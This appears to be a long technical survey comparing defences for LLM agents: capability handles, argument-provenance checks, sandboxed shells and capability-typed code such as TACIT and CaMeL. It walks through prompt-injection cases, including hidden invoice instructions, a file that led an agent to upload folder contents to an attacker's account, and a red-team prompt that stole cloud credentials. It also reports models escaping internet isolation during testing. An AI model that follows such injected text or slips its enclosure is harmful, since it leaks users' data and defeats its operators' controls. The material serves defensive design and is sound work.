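The tests of whether temporary grants let agents finish their work are more informative. In most of these runs, Qwen3-Coder 30B, a fairly small open model, attempted 37 coding problems five times each. Many of the problems required a file outside the starting set.

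| Access | Tasks completed | Runs that stayed in scope |
|---|---|---|
| Starting files only | 21% | 100% |
| PORTICO with temporary grants | 87% | 100% |
| Fixed allowlist | 97% | 92% |

Temporary grants recovered most of the work the fixed narrow grant had blocked. Some grants were still too narrow, some contracts lacked a rule the task needed, and sometimes the model failed to plan properly. In another set of 42 contract-model combinations, PORTICO completed 31, while a version without revocation completed all 42. Some of those contracts closed access too early and left no trusted way to reopen it, and some models didn't ask for a fresh grant.

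In a small comparison, agents were given tasks where the permitted and forbidden actions used the same basic operation. Agents under the ordinary setups finished all 20 runs but took one forbidden detour in each, while agents under PORTICO finished all 20 without any. An allowlist of fixed tools and paths couldn't distinguish a local read that belonged to the task from one that didn't.

On real Python projects such as Flask and Requests, the security difference disappeared, as all six setups, including full access, completed all 14 contracts without a forbidden effect. The test shows that PORTICO can run on real repositories, but none of the tasks led the model to do anything that PORTICO needed to block.

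It is also unclear how much the agent benefits from not seeing handles it can't use. Santos-Grueiro kept PORTICO's checks but showed the model a broad menu of possible actions throughout. In one set of tasks the model made more forbidden attempts with the broad menu, 84 against 67, and in another it made fewer, 39 against 48. In both setups, checking the handle when the call arrived stopped every forbidden attempt.

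### What PORTICO assumes

Every call has to pass through the monitor, because revoking the agent's handles accomplishes little if it also has an ordinary shell or another route to the network. When several calls run at once, the monitor has to check each handle again immediately before the call takes effect. Otherwise, a call it has already approved may finish after the grant ends.

The tool catalogue, which records what each call can read or change, must also be accurate. Keeping it accurate is fairly easy for a tool that reads one file and much harder for a shell command, which may read or change many files and start other programs. PORTICO extracts the files and network addresses from commands it can classify. It blocks known dangers, such as downloading a script straight into a shell, and refuses unclassified commands unless someone approves them.

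Finally, the contract must be right. A contract that grants too little blocks legitimate work, and if it grants too much, PORTICO allows the excess access. In the main tests, the same contract set the rules and defined the violations, so a score of zero violations shows only that PORTICO enforced the contract as written. The tests of access after closure were scored with separate files that the monitor never read.

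### Tracking where an argument came from

Handles control which resources an agent can use, but they do little to restrict the values it writes. In the invoice task, one supplier's hidden instruction can make the agent record 1.00 for a competitor even when every handle is legitimate. Two systems from 2026 address this by recording where each call's arguments came from.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) starts with an agent that reads the log of a failed build. The agent can reasonably take the name of the file that failed from the log, but the log's contents should not determine which tool runs, mark a change as approved or trigger a second write to a production database.

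His system, CXI, therefore gives each field of a call its own rule about where its value may come from. Before the agent can use a file name from the log, trusted code must check it against the repository and release it for the file-path field alone, so it can't fill the approval field. Copied text may go into a comment as evidence, but if another agent reads that comment later, the system treats the text as untrusted again.

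Some arguments, such as a code patch or a database command, have effects that their text doesn't make obvious. For these, CXI works out the exact change the call would make and requires authorisation for that change. The call must also use up a capability for the act of calling, so hostile text can't cause an extra retry. A digest (a short fingerprint computed from the data) ties all these permissions to one action. If anything in the action changes after the check, the digest no longer matches and the call fails.

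For the invoices, trusted code could release an amount only if it appears in the invoice whose id is in the call. This check would stop most attempts to falsify a competitor's amount.

In 400 coding episodes, Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised field, effect or call getting through. The agents safely completed the task in 231 episodes. Of the rest, 73 failed because the system couldn't parse the model's output, 61 because the proposed change wasn't authorised, and 35 because the authorised change didn't solve the problem. The gate checks only whether a change is authorised, so a bad patch can pass. It also relies on the code that decides which changes are acceptable being correct.

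*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why such checks have to wait until the call. Suppose a mail skill, a reusable package of instructions and code, always calls `send_email(body)`. One version's instructions tell the model to fill in a fixed template, and another's tell it to copy in a password. Both versions have the same code, so a code review can't distinguish them. A check just before the call runs can inspect the actual body.

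PACE freezes the arguments at that point and makes two checks. First, it works out the call's effects and compares them with a capability derived from the user's authenticated request. The capability limits the purpose, resources, arguments, budget and duration, and nothing the model writes can create or widen it. Second, PACE keeps a graph of how data has moved through the task and looks for a path from secret or untrusted data to an unsafe effect. If it finds one, it computes the least disruptive way to break the path, which may mean blocking the call. PACE can recognise a secret re-encoded in certain fixed ways, but misses one that the model paraphrases, translates or splits into pieces.

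Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three families of models. PACE had the lowest attack success in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14, while task success on the full benchmarks fell by at most three percentage points. An attacker that adapted to the defence failed on all 30 targets outside the user's authority. Li and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time and found that most of the security came from comparing effects with the user's request, the part closest to a capability check.

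These results come from a more permissive version than the one the proofs cover. The proven version keeps every cut and rechecks the final call, while the tested version can restore a call that the path check blocked if the request authorises it, and can run some repaired calls without rechecking them. Its low attack rates were measured on those benchmarks, and the proofs don't guarantee that it keeps unsafe paths in the graph cut.

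## The case for keeping a general shell inside a sandbox

Narrow tools, handles and task contracts all require someone to decide in advance which operations an agent will need. Many agent developers prefer to give the model a general shell inside a sandbox that holds only what the task requires, and to enforce the security rules at the sandbox's boundary.

This view is most convincing for coding. In the failing-test task, the agent needs a sandbox even if all its tools are narrow, because the tests run code it has just edited. Once the sandbox is in place, replacing the shell with narrow tools adds less protection than it would without one.

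### Familiar commands and unforeseen combinations

A model must rely on a description to use a company's own tool, but its training data contains many programs and manuals that use `grep`, the Unix command for searching text. In *Unix Was a Love Letter to Agents*, Haldar attributes this to the Unix culture of writing everything down, which produced documents that later became training data. He thinks a language model is exactly the user Unix was designed for, one that reads documentation and combines small commands into larger jobs.

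A shell also lets the agent combine operations in ways no tool designer planned for. Schmid (2026), in *How Foundational Models Became Superhuman in Bash* (Bash is a common Unix shell), gives three simplified examples from his own agents' work. In the first, the agent renames a parameter in four files. Its script counts how often each old snippet occurs and stops before writing anything if a count is wrong, so a mismatch can't leave the files half changed. In the second, the agent looks for the change that made a test fail intermittently. It makes a separate copy of the repository, runs the test five times on each version it tries, and counts a version as bad if at least three runs fail. In the third, the server logs are too big for the model to read, so the agent loads the compressed logs into a temporary database, matches errors to requests, and returns five short records. A designer could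 write a typed tool for any of these jobs, but would first have to realise that someone would need it.

A few months earlier, Schmid had argued that coding agents should start with small dedicated tools, because careless shell commands could flood the model's input with text, return baffling errors, or damage a file through misplaced quotation marks. He changed his mind as models got better at writing commands and runtimes began to provide the protections, for example by shortening long output and reporting whether a command failed. He now sees this as a case of the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods that improve with computing power beat hand-built shortcuts. A specialised tool is often based on a guess about what the model can't do by itself, which goes out of date when a better model arrives.

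When Schmid compared the two setups on the same coding tasks, the shell did as well or better. He doesn't report scores or the number of tasks, so this is closer to an experienced developer's judgement than a measurement. He still keeps a separate tool for viewing images, because a shell's text output can't show the model a screenshot, and he prefers a dedicated tool for controlling a browser.

### Vercel's d0 agent

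Vercel, a web application hosting company, published a much-simplified agent, d0, in December 2025. Employees ask d0 questions in Slack, and it translates them into SQL queries to run against the company's analytics database. Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent's tools* explains how its engineers rebuilt d0 around a shell.

The first version had 17 tools. Some looked up information (`SearchCatalog`, `LoadEntityDetails`), some planned or checked a query (`GenerateAnalysisPlan`, `JoinPathFinder`, `SyntaxValidator`), one ran it (`ExecuteSQL`), and others formatted or explained the results. The engineers had expected the model to get lost in the database's structure, join tables wrongly and invent table names, so they chose what information it saw and added checks to each interaction. The agent worked, but it was slow and fragile. They had to add another patch for every unusual case and readjust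 the constraints for every new model.

The team then deleted most of this. Vercel already had a semantic layer, a folder of text files that define each measure and describe how the tables fit together. The new version copies these files into a sandbox and lets the model, Claude Opus 4.5, explore them with ordinary commands such as `grep`, `cat` and `ls` before it writes a query. Vercel compared the two versions on five representative questions. (Tokens are the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes.)

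| | 17 tools | Shell over files |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered successfully | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Average time | 274.8 seconds | 77.4 seconds |
| Average tokens | about 102,000 | about 61,000 |
| Average steps | about 12 | about 7 |

In its worst case, the old version took 724 seconds, 100 steps and 145,463 tokens before failing. The new version answered the same question in 141 seconds, with 19 steps and 67,483 tokens.

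Vercel concludes that its tools had been replacing the model's own reasoning, and that the best agents might have the fewest tools. It adds that the approach worked only because the files were already clear and consistent documentation, and that with messy files the agent would have produced bad queries faster.

Five questions are too few to establish a success rate. The difference between 80% and 100% is one question, and an agent that succeeds 80% of the time would get all five right about one time in three. The failed run also distorts the timing, because it took over half of the old version's total time if the average includes it. On the other four questions, the averages would be about 163 seconds for the old version and 62 for the new one, which is still a large gap. The step counts are inconsistent, because five runs averaging 12 steps total 60, fewer than the failed run took alone.

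Vercel also changed the tools, the prompts and the way the model got its background information at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the shell. Vercel also sells the sandbox the new agent runs in, though it later published a less favorable result. Its *Testing if "bash is all you need"* reports a test by the evaluation company Braintrust in which a shell agent at first answered 52.7% of questions about structured data correctly and an SQL agent answered 100%. Later fixes narrowed the gap.

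The most important detail in d0's code for the choice between a shell and narrow tools is that the agent accesses the database through a separate tool, not through the shell. The code lists two tools, `ExecuteCommand` and `ExecuteSQL`, although Vercel describes the new agent as having only one. `ExecuteCommand` runs shell commands in the sandbox, over copies of documentation files. `ExecuteSQL` queries the database, and the old version had a separate tool for this too. `ExecuteSQL` isn't especially narrow if it accepts any query, but Vercel says in a description of a talk on d0 that the agent queries the data warehouse through a read-only schema. Vercel's *OSS Data Analyst*, an open-source agent, divides the work in the same way. In another data analyst template, Vercel blocks the sandbox's outbound network access and runs queries as a database user that can only read.

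Most of the tools Vercel deleted helped the model reason. `JoinPathFinder` helped it connect tables and never limited what the agent could reach, so deleting it gave an attacker no additional access. The d0 case is some evidence that such tools can stop being useful, but it doesn't show that an agent can do without the tools that limit its authority. A better model that doesn't need help finding the right table may still follow an instruction hidden in a customer's comment.

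### Why coding agents have sandboxed shells

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally relied on its users to stop harmful actions. It could read files freely but had to ask before writing, running shell commands or using the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users began to tire of the requests within weeks and approved about 93% of them. People paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them.

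Anthropic then put the shell in a sandbox, where most commands can run without approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that this cut approval requests by 84% in the company's own use.

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent. Its *Agent Sandboxing* reports that including `zsh`, which is itself a shell, and even `find` in lists of approved commands gave agents more power than the company wanted. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues would replace `find` with a narrower tool, but Cursor decided against very detailed lists and built a sandbox in which commands run automatically but without network access.

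*Sandbox*, a page in OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent Codex, also mentions approval fatigue, and adds that users can rely on enforced limits as well as on the agent's intentions. OpenAI (2026) describes how its own staff use Codex with a network policy that allows expected sites, blocks some others and asks about unfamiliar ones. Codex's login credentials stay in the operating system's protected store. A few harmless commands, such as those that list or view GitHub pull requests, can run outside the sandbox without approval. These exceptions resemble narrow tools, but each rule matches only the beginning of a command.

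Codex can log the user's prompts, approvals, tool results and the network requests that the sandbox blocked. This is also OpenAI's answer to the complaint that a shell leaves a poor record. Ordinary security logs record that a process started or a file changed, but not why. With the additional Codex logs, a reviewer can compare what the agent did with what the user asked for.

Anthropic argues for putting security at the boundary mainly because defences inside the model only make an attack less likely to succeed. In one benchmark, about 0.1% of single injection attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, but the figure rose to 5–6% when attackers could adapt and try 100 times.

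In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher sent an employee what looked like an ordinary request to run a prompt in Claude Code. The prompt's setup steps included reading the employee's cloud credentials and sending them to an outside address. The agent did both in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, a model-based defence had nothing unusual to detect. A sandbox that hid the credentials file or blocked the address would have stopped the theft.

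These are good reasons to prefer a sandboxed shell to one that keeps asking for permission, which is the comparison the companies mostly make. They don't report testing a sandboxed shell against a set of narrow tools. The 84% figure measures convenience and provides little evidence of how many attacks the sandbox stops.

### What a sandbox limits

The operating system enforces a sandbox's limits while a command runs, so they apply however the model words the command. Claude Code's sandbox lets a command write only to specified folders. Network traffic can leave only through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks each destination against a list of approved hosts. Any process the command starts inherits these limits, so a script can't escape them by launching another script.

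A virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system, separates the agent further. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in one. The code can access the folders the user has shared but no other files on the real computer, and the virtual machine has its own list of processes.

The file limits and the network limits depend on each other. An agent that can read private keys and contact any host can leak the keys. An agent that can't use the network but can write anywhere on the disk can change a startup file that later runs outside the sandbox with the user's full access. Claude Code's sandbox originally allowed commands to read files outside the project, so it relied on the network limit to keep the user's keys from leaking.

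A sandbox's protection also depends on which parts of the agent run inside it. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and is off by default. The built-in file and web tools follow separate permission rules, and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. The web tool may therefore still be able to reach a host that the sandbox blocks. Anthropic advises running the whole program inside a container or similar enclosure to put everything behind one boundary.

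Even a complete enclosure may have flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models under test got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into other systems. A supporter of sandboxes can reply that the remedy is a better enclosure, and OpenAI is building more isolated sandboxes, along with network controls that should hold even if an attacker compromises one component. It is also monitoring the models' reasoning more closely and adding alignment training, so it doesn't rely on the enclosure alone. A shell makes the enclosure harder to build, because an agent that can run any program can run one that looks for flaws in the enclosure.

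### Harmful requests that the sandbox permits

A sandbox that checks only destinations can't tell whether a request to an approved host is harmful. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its list of approved hosts included `api.anthropic.com`. An outsider showed Anthropic how an attacker could exploit this. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on its list.

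Anthropic now thinks of approving a host as granting a capability, because approval allows every operation the host offers. It added a proxy that passes a request to its servers only if the request carries the virtual machine's own session token, so a request with the attacker's key now fails.

Credentials inside a sandbox cause a similar problem. If the agent holds a GitHub login that can delete branches (separate lines of work in a repository), a malicious deletion looks like any other authorised request. The cloud version of Claude Code therefore keeps the user's GitHub credential outside the virtual machine, where a proxy adds it to each request. The agent's software has only a short-lived credential for the session. According to Anthropic's security documentation, the proxy refuses to delete branches or to push anything other than a branch. It functions as a narrow tool because it checks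 the operation as well as the destination.

Anthropic advises caution about such custom parts. The standard components of its sandboxes held up, while the part that failed in the upload attack was a proxy its engineers had written. The same warning applies to narrow typed tools, since each one is also new code that few attackers have tested. But a sandbox loses much of its advantage over typed tools if it needs a custom proxy for every service the agent uses.

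### The invoice task in a sandbox

For the invoice task, a sandbox could have these settings:

```
/invoices      the June folder, read-only
/work          an empty folder, read and write, deleted afterwards
network        none
credentials    none
result         /work/total.txt
```

The agent can use a shell freely within these limits. When it finishes, an ordinary program outside the sandbox checks that `total.txt` contains a single number and emails that number to the accounts team.

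A sandboxed shell handles varied file formats well. One supplier might send an invoice as a scanned page, another as a spreadsheet and a third in a compressed folder. The agent can write a short script for each, as long as the sandbox includes the programs it needs. With typed tools, a developer would have to extend `read_invoice` for every new format.

A simpler setup would put the user's mail login inside the sandbox, allow access to the mail server, and let the agent send the message itself. The two setups respond differently to instructions hidden in an invoice:

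| Injected instruction | Mail login inside the sandbox | Mail program outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Email the user's private keys to a stranger | Fails: the keys aren't in the sandbox | Fails for the same reason |
| Delete the other invoices | Fails: the folder is read-only | Fails for the same reason |
| Email the other invoices to a stranger | Works: the mail server is an approved host | Fails: the program sends one number to one address |
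| Tell the accounts team to use a new bank account | Works: the agent writes the message | Fails: the program accepts only a number |
| Record 9,400 for this invoice instead of 940 | Works | Works |
| Record 1.00 for a competitor's invoice | Works | Works |

The mail program, a narrow typed tool, prevents two attacks that the sandbox can't. The shell does the reading and adding, where flexibility helps and the sandbox contains mistakes. Vercel divided the work in roughly this way in d0.

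Neither setup stops the false amounts, and neither did the typed tools, because the agent is supposed to write a number to `total.txt`. A separate sandbox for each invoice would protect the competitor's amount, just as a separate model call would.

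## The case for letting agents write code that can use only granted capabilities

A shell lets an agent compute, which includes looping, parsing files and combining results. It also gives the agent authority to act on every file, program and network address the shell can reach. Most arguments for the shell are about computation, and most arguments against it are about authority. A fourth approach separates the two by letting the agent write any program, but running it where it can affect the outside world only through functions and objects someone has given it.

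Ordinary Python doesn't work this way, because any script can import the `os` module and delete files. Suppose instead that the interpreter has no such module and no way to open files or network connections, and that the developer supplies three functions for the invoice task. The agent could then write:

```python
total = 0
for inv in list_invoices():
    text = read_invoice(inv)
    total += amount_due(text)   # a function the agent wrote
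send_total(total)
```

If a supplier changes its invoice layout, the agent can rewrite `amount_due` without anyone having to build a new tool. A mistake in that function gives a wrong total, but no code the agent writes there can read the user's private keys.

Pydantic, which makes software for Python developers, argues that the usual way of building a sandbox is backwards. Developers start with a complete computer and remove access until it seems safe, so anything they forget to remove stays available. If they start with nothing and add functions one at a time, forgetting one only makes a task fail.

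### Checking the code before it runs

Odersky and colleagues apply this idea in TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types). It uses Scala 3, a programming language whose compiler can record in a value's type which capabilities that value can use. TACIT is an MCP server, so existing agents can connect to it without modification. It handles a piece of code in four steps:

1. The model writes a snippet of Scala and sends it as the argument of a tool call.
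2. The compiler checks the snippet in "safe mode", which forbids language features that could hide a capability, such as unchecked type conversions.
3. If the check fails, TACIT runs none of the snippet and returns the compiler's error message so that the model can try again.
4. If the check succeeds, TACIT runs the snippet, which can reach files, other programs and the network only through TACIT's own library.

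The check depends on how Scala writes function types. A function that adds one to a number has the type `Int -> Int`, where the plain arrow means that the function is pure, or holds no capabilities. A function that writes text to a file `f` has the type `String ->{f} Unit`, where the braces list its capabilities and `Unit` means that it returns no useful value. The compiler works out these lists itself and rejects any attempt to use the file-writing function where the program requires a pure one.

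In TACIT, a snippet reads files by calling `requestFileSystem` with a folder name and a block of code. The block receives a capability for that folder, and the capability expires when the block ends. If an agent tries to keep its access by returning a function that still uses the capability, the compiler rejects the snippet. The function's type would have to list the capability, but the block's return type can't refer to something that exists only inside the block. In one test run, an agent got this error when it tried to return a list of file entries, because each entry carries access to the folder. TACIT catches the mistake before any code runs, while PORTICO's monitor catches an expired handle when the agent tries to use it.

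The library still checks at run time that each path lies inside the folder. It also has to limit which folders an agent can request, because the agent's own code names the folder. In another example, about comparing confidential contracts, the developer chooses the resources by supplying two ready-made capabilities, a document database and one output file.

### Keeping secrets from the model

TACIT can also let an agent work with a secret that its model never sees. When a snippet reads a file from a folder marked as classified, it gets the contents inside a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent can apply a function to the contents with the wrapper's `map` method, but `map` accepts only pure functions and wraps the result again. A pure function can't print, write to a file or send a network request, so the contents stay inside the wrapper.

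The compiler accepts this snippet, which combines two steps from an example by Odersky and colleagues:

```scala
val summary = requestFileSystem("/data") {
  val doc = readClassified("secret/contract.txt")
  chat("Summarize:", doc)
}
println(summary)
val length = summary.map(_.length)
```

Here `chat` sends the contract to a second language model, which the user trusts with the secret, and returns a wrapped summary. When the snippet prints the summary, the user's terminal shows the text, but the agent's model receives only `Classified(****)`. The last line counts the characters in the summary, which the compiler allows because counting is a pure operation. The count is wrapped too.

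The compiler rejected a snippet that an agent wrote during the tests. Shortened and with some names changed, it reads:

```scala
requestFileSystem("secrets") {
  val key = readClassified("/secrets/github.txt")
  key.map(k => println(k))
}
```

Printing requires a capability, which the compiler names `x$1`. The function passed to `map` therefore has the type `String ->{x$1} Unit`, but `map` requires `String -> Unit`. The compiler reports a type mismatch and the snippet never runs, so it doesn't read the key.

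An ordinary sandbox would miss this kind of leak, because it lets the agent both read the file and contact the company that runs its model. But the wrapper protects only the files that someone has marked, so if a developer has pasted an API key into an ordinary source file, the agent reads the key as plain text.

TACIT also doesn't stop hostile text from influencing the agent. If the invoices are ordinary files, the model can read an injected instruction and write a valid program that falsifies a competitor's amount.

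### TACIT's results

Odersky and colleagues tested the wrapper on a sample software project with a folder of secrets. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 injected instructions, and added 11 malicious requests from the user. Five of the user's requests asked for secrets outright, and six gave a pretext, such as that the user was an administrator who had to replace passwords in an emergency. This made 131 trials for each model, with and without the wrapper.

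| | With the wrapper | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with no leak, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.5% |
| Trials with no leak, MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 91.6% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 83.3% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, MiniMax M2.5 | 90.0% | 88.3% |

Without the wrapper, malicious users caused both of Sonnet's leaks and eight of MiniMax's eleven. Injected instructions caused the other three.

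A trial counted as safe if no secret appeared in the agent's output. The wrapper removes secrets from the output by design, so the perfect scores mainly confirm that the implementation works. They provide little evidence about other kinds of harm, such as a malicious change to the code. The higher completion rates probably don't mean that the wrapper helps agents complete tasks. Odersky and colleagues suspect that Sonnet's low score without it may be an artefact, because the model often ran out of time or turns and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

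They also ran TACIT on AgentDojo, with 963 attacks on each of two models, and only one attack succeeded. In that case, the user had asked for one hotel and an injected review recommended another. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, and the benchmark counted the other hotel's name in the answer as a success for the attacker. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system from 2025 that also runs programs written by a model, had likewise let through one attack on the same two models. The systems differed more in how many of the users' tasks they completed:

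| | CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT, Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL, o4-mini-high | TACIT, o4-mini-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% | 56.9% | 62.5% | 59.0% |
| Office work | 53.8% | 50.5% | 81.4% | 52.9% |
| Slack | 48.6% | 40.0% | 68.6% | 47.6% |
| Travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | 74.3% | 68.6% |

Odersky and colleagues call TACIT and CaMeL comparable. That is roughly right for Gemini 2.5 Pro, except on the travel tasks, where CaMeL almost always failed. With o4-mini-high, TACIT did worse than CaMeL in all four areas, by more than 28 percentage points in office work. The comparison doesn't include an agent with ordinary tools, so it doesn't show how much either system lowered the agent's performance.

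It is also unclear how strictly this version of TACIT enforced purity. `map` is supposed to accept only functions without side effects, but the agents' instructions include a warning that side effects inside a `map` function happen immediately.

Odersky and colleagues compared TACIT with ordinary tool calls on tau2-bench, in which agents handle simulated customer requests for an airline and a shop. Three models each did better with TACIT in both settings, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. Odersky and colleagues attribute this to the typed results and the compiler's error messages. At most 7.93% of snippets needed a retry, and those usually compiled after one or two attempts. However, the customer-service functions take and return ordinary data, so these tasks test a model's ability to write typed Scala more than its ability to work with restricted capabilities.

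On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% with ordinary tools, a difference of about five problems. Odersky and colleagues think the score may have dropped because coding relies more on habits learned from the shell.

### When the code starts another program

TACIT's guarantee stops when a snippet starts an external program, because the compiler hasn't checked that program. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that the protection then depends on the list of permitted commands. They advise limiting the list to specific safe commands, such as `git diff` and `sbt`, and adding a sandbox where security is critical.

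But `sbt`, Scala's build tool, compiles and runs a project's own code, so in the failing-test task it has the same weakness as the `run_tests` tool. One example in the library's documentation requests permission for `pip` and `python`, then runs a Python script. TACIT's strict mode blocks file commands such as `cat` and `rm`, but a Python script can read and delete files without them.

The coding agents in the SWE-bench test could also request permission to run external programs, so their score doesn't show how well an agent can write software when limited to code that the compiler checks.

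A developer could let the agent edit the repository through capabilities and run the tests in a separate sandbox with no credentials or network access. The capabilities would protect the real files and secrets, and the sandbox would contain the tests.

Even without external programs, a snippet could leak a little information through timing, for example by running longer when a secret has a certain value. The underlying type system has machine-checked proofs, but Odersky and colleagues say safe mode still needs a further proof.

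### Removing the dangerous functions at run time

According to Odersky and colleagues, Scala 3 is the only production-ready language that tracks capabilities in this way. Other systems let the model write JavaScript or Python and run it in an environment that lacks the dangerous functions.

Varda and Pai's *Code Mode* describes such a system from Cloudflare, which hosts programs on its network. The system turns the tools of connected MCP servers into a programming interface, and the model writes a program that calls them. The program runs in an isolate, a small separate JavaScript environment that starts within milliseconds, so each program can have a new one. The usual network functions, `fetch()` and `connect()`, throw errors. The program instead receives "bindings", objects that each give access to one connected server. Calls through a binding go to a supervising program, which adds the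 access token, so the model's code never holds a token it could leak.

A binding is close to an object capability. Varda and Pai prefer bindings to network filters because a supervisor may not know which traffic a service needs, and the model may not be able to guess which requests a filter will block.

The protection still depends on what each binding allows. Varda and Pai's example connects a documentation server with four functions, including `fetch_generic_url_content`, which can fetch any web address. A program with no network access of its own could use that function to send data out, which is the danger OWASP describes in tools that fetch URLs.

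For services with thousands of operations, Cloudflare's *Code Mode MCP server patterns* describes giving the program broader access. The program can search a description of the service and call one function that sends authenticated requests to the service. It never receives the credential, but it can make any request the credential allows unless the host refuses. Cloudflare warns that running code this way "does not replace authorization" and tells developers to check permissions before any request takes effect.

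Gubler's *Introducing helm* describes a framework that checks whether each operation is permitted. In his demo, the model's JavaScript can use only a limited console and an object that forwards its calls to another process, which allows each call, asks the user or refuses. A developer might allow reading files, require approval for writing them and forbid deleting them. The built-in operations also include a shell, and a developer who allows it without restrictions loses most of the benefit of these checks.

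### Small interpreters and WebAssembly

Pydantic's *Monty* describes a Python interpreter that the company wrote for code generated by language models. In its example, the model writes a program to work out how long a chocolate bar could power a light bulb. The program calls a function named `nutrition`, which runs outside the interpreter and returns the bar's calories, and then calculates the answer, 26.7 hours. The program can't reach anything else, because the interpreter provides no files, network or environment variables (settings in which programs often keep passwords).

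Pydantic's *Security Model* explains that all of this isolation comes from the interpreter, with no container or virtual machine around it. Prefect, a company that uses Monty, points out on a Pydantic page that when the interpreter is embedded in another program, "a sandbox escape is a host compromise". Pydantic has patched one vulnerability after inviting people to attack Monty. The current version runs code in separate worker processes, and Pydantic sells a version that adds isolation by the operating system. Willison's *Running Pydantic’s Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly* describes putting Monty inside a second sandbox, so that an attacker would have to escape both.

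Monty supports only part of Python, and Pydantic says it will probably never support third-party packages. In the invoice task, an agent with a sandboxed shell could use any installed program to read a scanned page. With Monty, the developer would have to supply a function for that.

WebAssembly, which Willison used for the outer sandbox, is a program format that many languages can compile to. A WebAssembly module can compute using its own memory, but it must declare any outside functions it needs, called imports, and whoever starts the module supplies them. Components, a newer form of package, also declare the types of data that pass through their imports. A reviewer can read the list of imports before running the program, but a broad import gives the program excess authority, just as a broad binding does in Code Mode.

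### CaMeL and labels on data

CaMeL uses the word "capabilities" for labels attached to data. One model, the planner, writes a program from the user's request before it receives any tool results. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks policies before each tool call.

In the invoice task, the planner could write a program that has the second model extract one amount from each invoice and then sends the total. As with the separate model calls suggested earlier, an instruction hidden in an invoice could falsify only the amount extracted from that invoice. It couldn't add a step to the program, because the planner never reads the invoices. If the program tried to use an email address from an invoice as the recipient, the interpreter would have a record that the address came from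 a supplier, and a policy could block the call.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox that permits email, where an injected prompt can still leak sensitive data in a plausible message. CaMeL can block that message because of where the data came from. CXI and PACE make similar checks on a call's arguments.

Writing the whole program first works better for totalling invoices than for fixing a failing test, where the next step depends on what the test prints. The planner also has to know the form of each tool's results in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) had to add full descriptions of these results to the tools in two benchmarks before CaMeL could achieve reasonable task success. The paper describes this as a modest job that a developer does once for each set of tools.

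Odersky and colleagues object that the labels disappear once data enters a model's conversation as ordinary text, whereas TACIT keeps secrets wrapped from one snippet to the next. They also point out that CaMeL's restricted Python doesn't let programs define their own functions, while TACIT allows most of Scala. In exchange for this flexibility, TACIT offers less protection against injected instructions. Its agent reads unclassified results as it works and can change its plan in response, so an injected instruction can redirect it in a way that CaMeL's fixed program prevents.

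### Endless loops and repeated calls

Capabilities limit what a program can reach but not how long it runs or how much memory it uses. A program with no access to files or the network can still tie up a processor with an endless loop or fill the computer's memory. A loop can also repeat a permitted action. When an agent calls tools one at a time, the model has to request each call, while a script could call `send_total` thousands of times without another request from the model.

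The designs rely on different components for security and stop runaway programs in different ways:

| | What has to work correctly | What stops a runaway program |
|---|---|---|
| TACIT | The Scala compiler, TACIT's library, the program that runs the code, and any model trusted with secrets | The types set no time limit, so the host must; external commands have a default limit of 30 seconds |
| Code Mode | The isolate, the supervising program and the checks in the connected tools | Limits on processor time and requests to other services |
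| Monty | The interpreter and the functions the developer supplies | Limits on time, memory and calls to outside functions |
| WebAssembly | The runtime and the imported functions | The runtime must count instructions or interrupt the program |
| CaMeL | The interpreter, the labels and the policies | Programs can't use recursion (functions that call themselves), but the host must limit long loops |

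An example in Cloudflare's *Custom limits* allows a program 10 milliseconds of processor time and five requests to other services. A program that exceeds either limit stops with an error.

Monty's limits also hold against code that tries to keep running after an error. Pydantic's *Resource limits* explains that programs can't catch the errors for exceeding the time, memory or outside-call limits. If the interpreter doesn't stop the program within a short grace period, the host kills the worker process. The time limits don't cover the time spent preparing the code to run, so Monty separately limits how complicated a program's structure can be.

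*Security model*, the documentation of a small runtime for the programming language Erlang, warns that a WebAssembly module that fails to start can leave memory in use. A hostile module can fail repeatedly until no memory is left, unless the host cleans up after each attempt. *Operationalizing CaMeL* recommends replacing CaMeL's Python with a specialised language in which every loop has a fixed limit.

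Stopping a program doesn't undo the calls it has already made. If a script reaches its time limit halfway through a batch of supplier payments, the earlier payments have still gone out, and the agent may repeat them if it restarts the script from the beginning.

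## Whether narrow tools combine into general execution

In Miller's terms, a list of narrow tools defines an agent's permissions, and the dispute is over how much authority the agent gains by combining them. Narrow tools can give an agent nearly the power of a shell if one of them accepts a program as an argument, or if one writes code that another runs. They can also leak data if one tool reads it and another sends it out.

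### Programs inside arguments

SQL is a programming language, so every query the model gives to `execute_sql` is a program. What a query can do depends on the database and the account it runs under. It may be limited to reading one table. On other systems it can delete records, loop, call stored programs, or read files and start programs on the database server.

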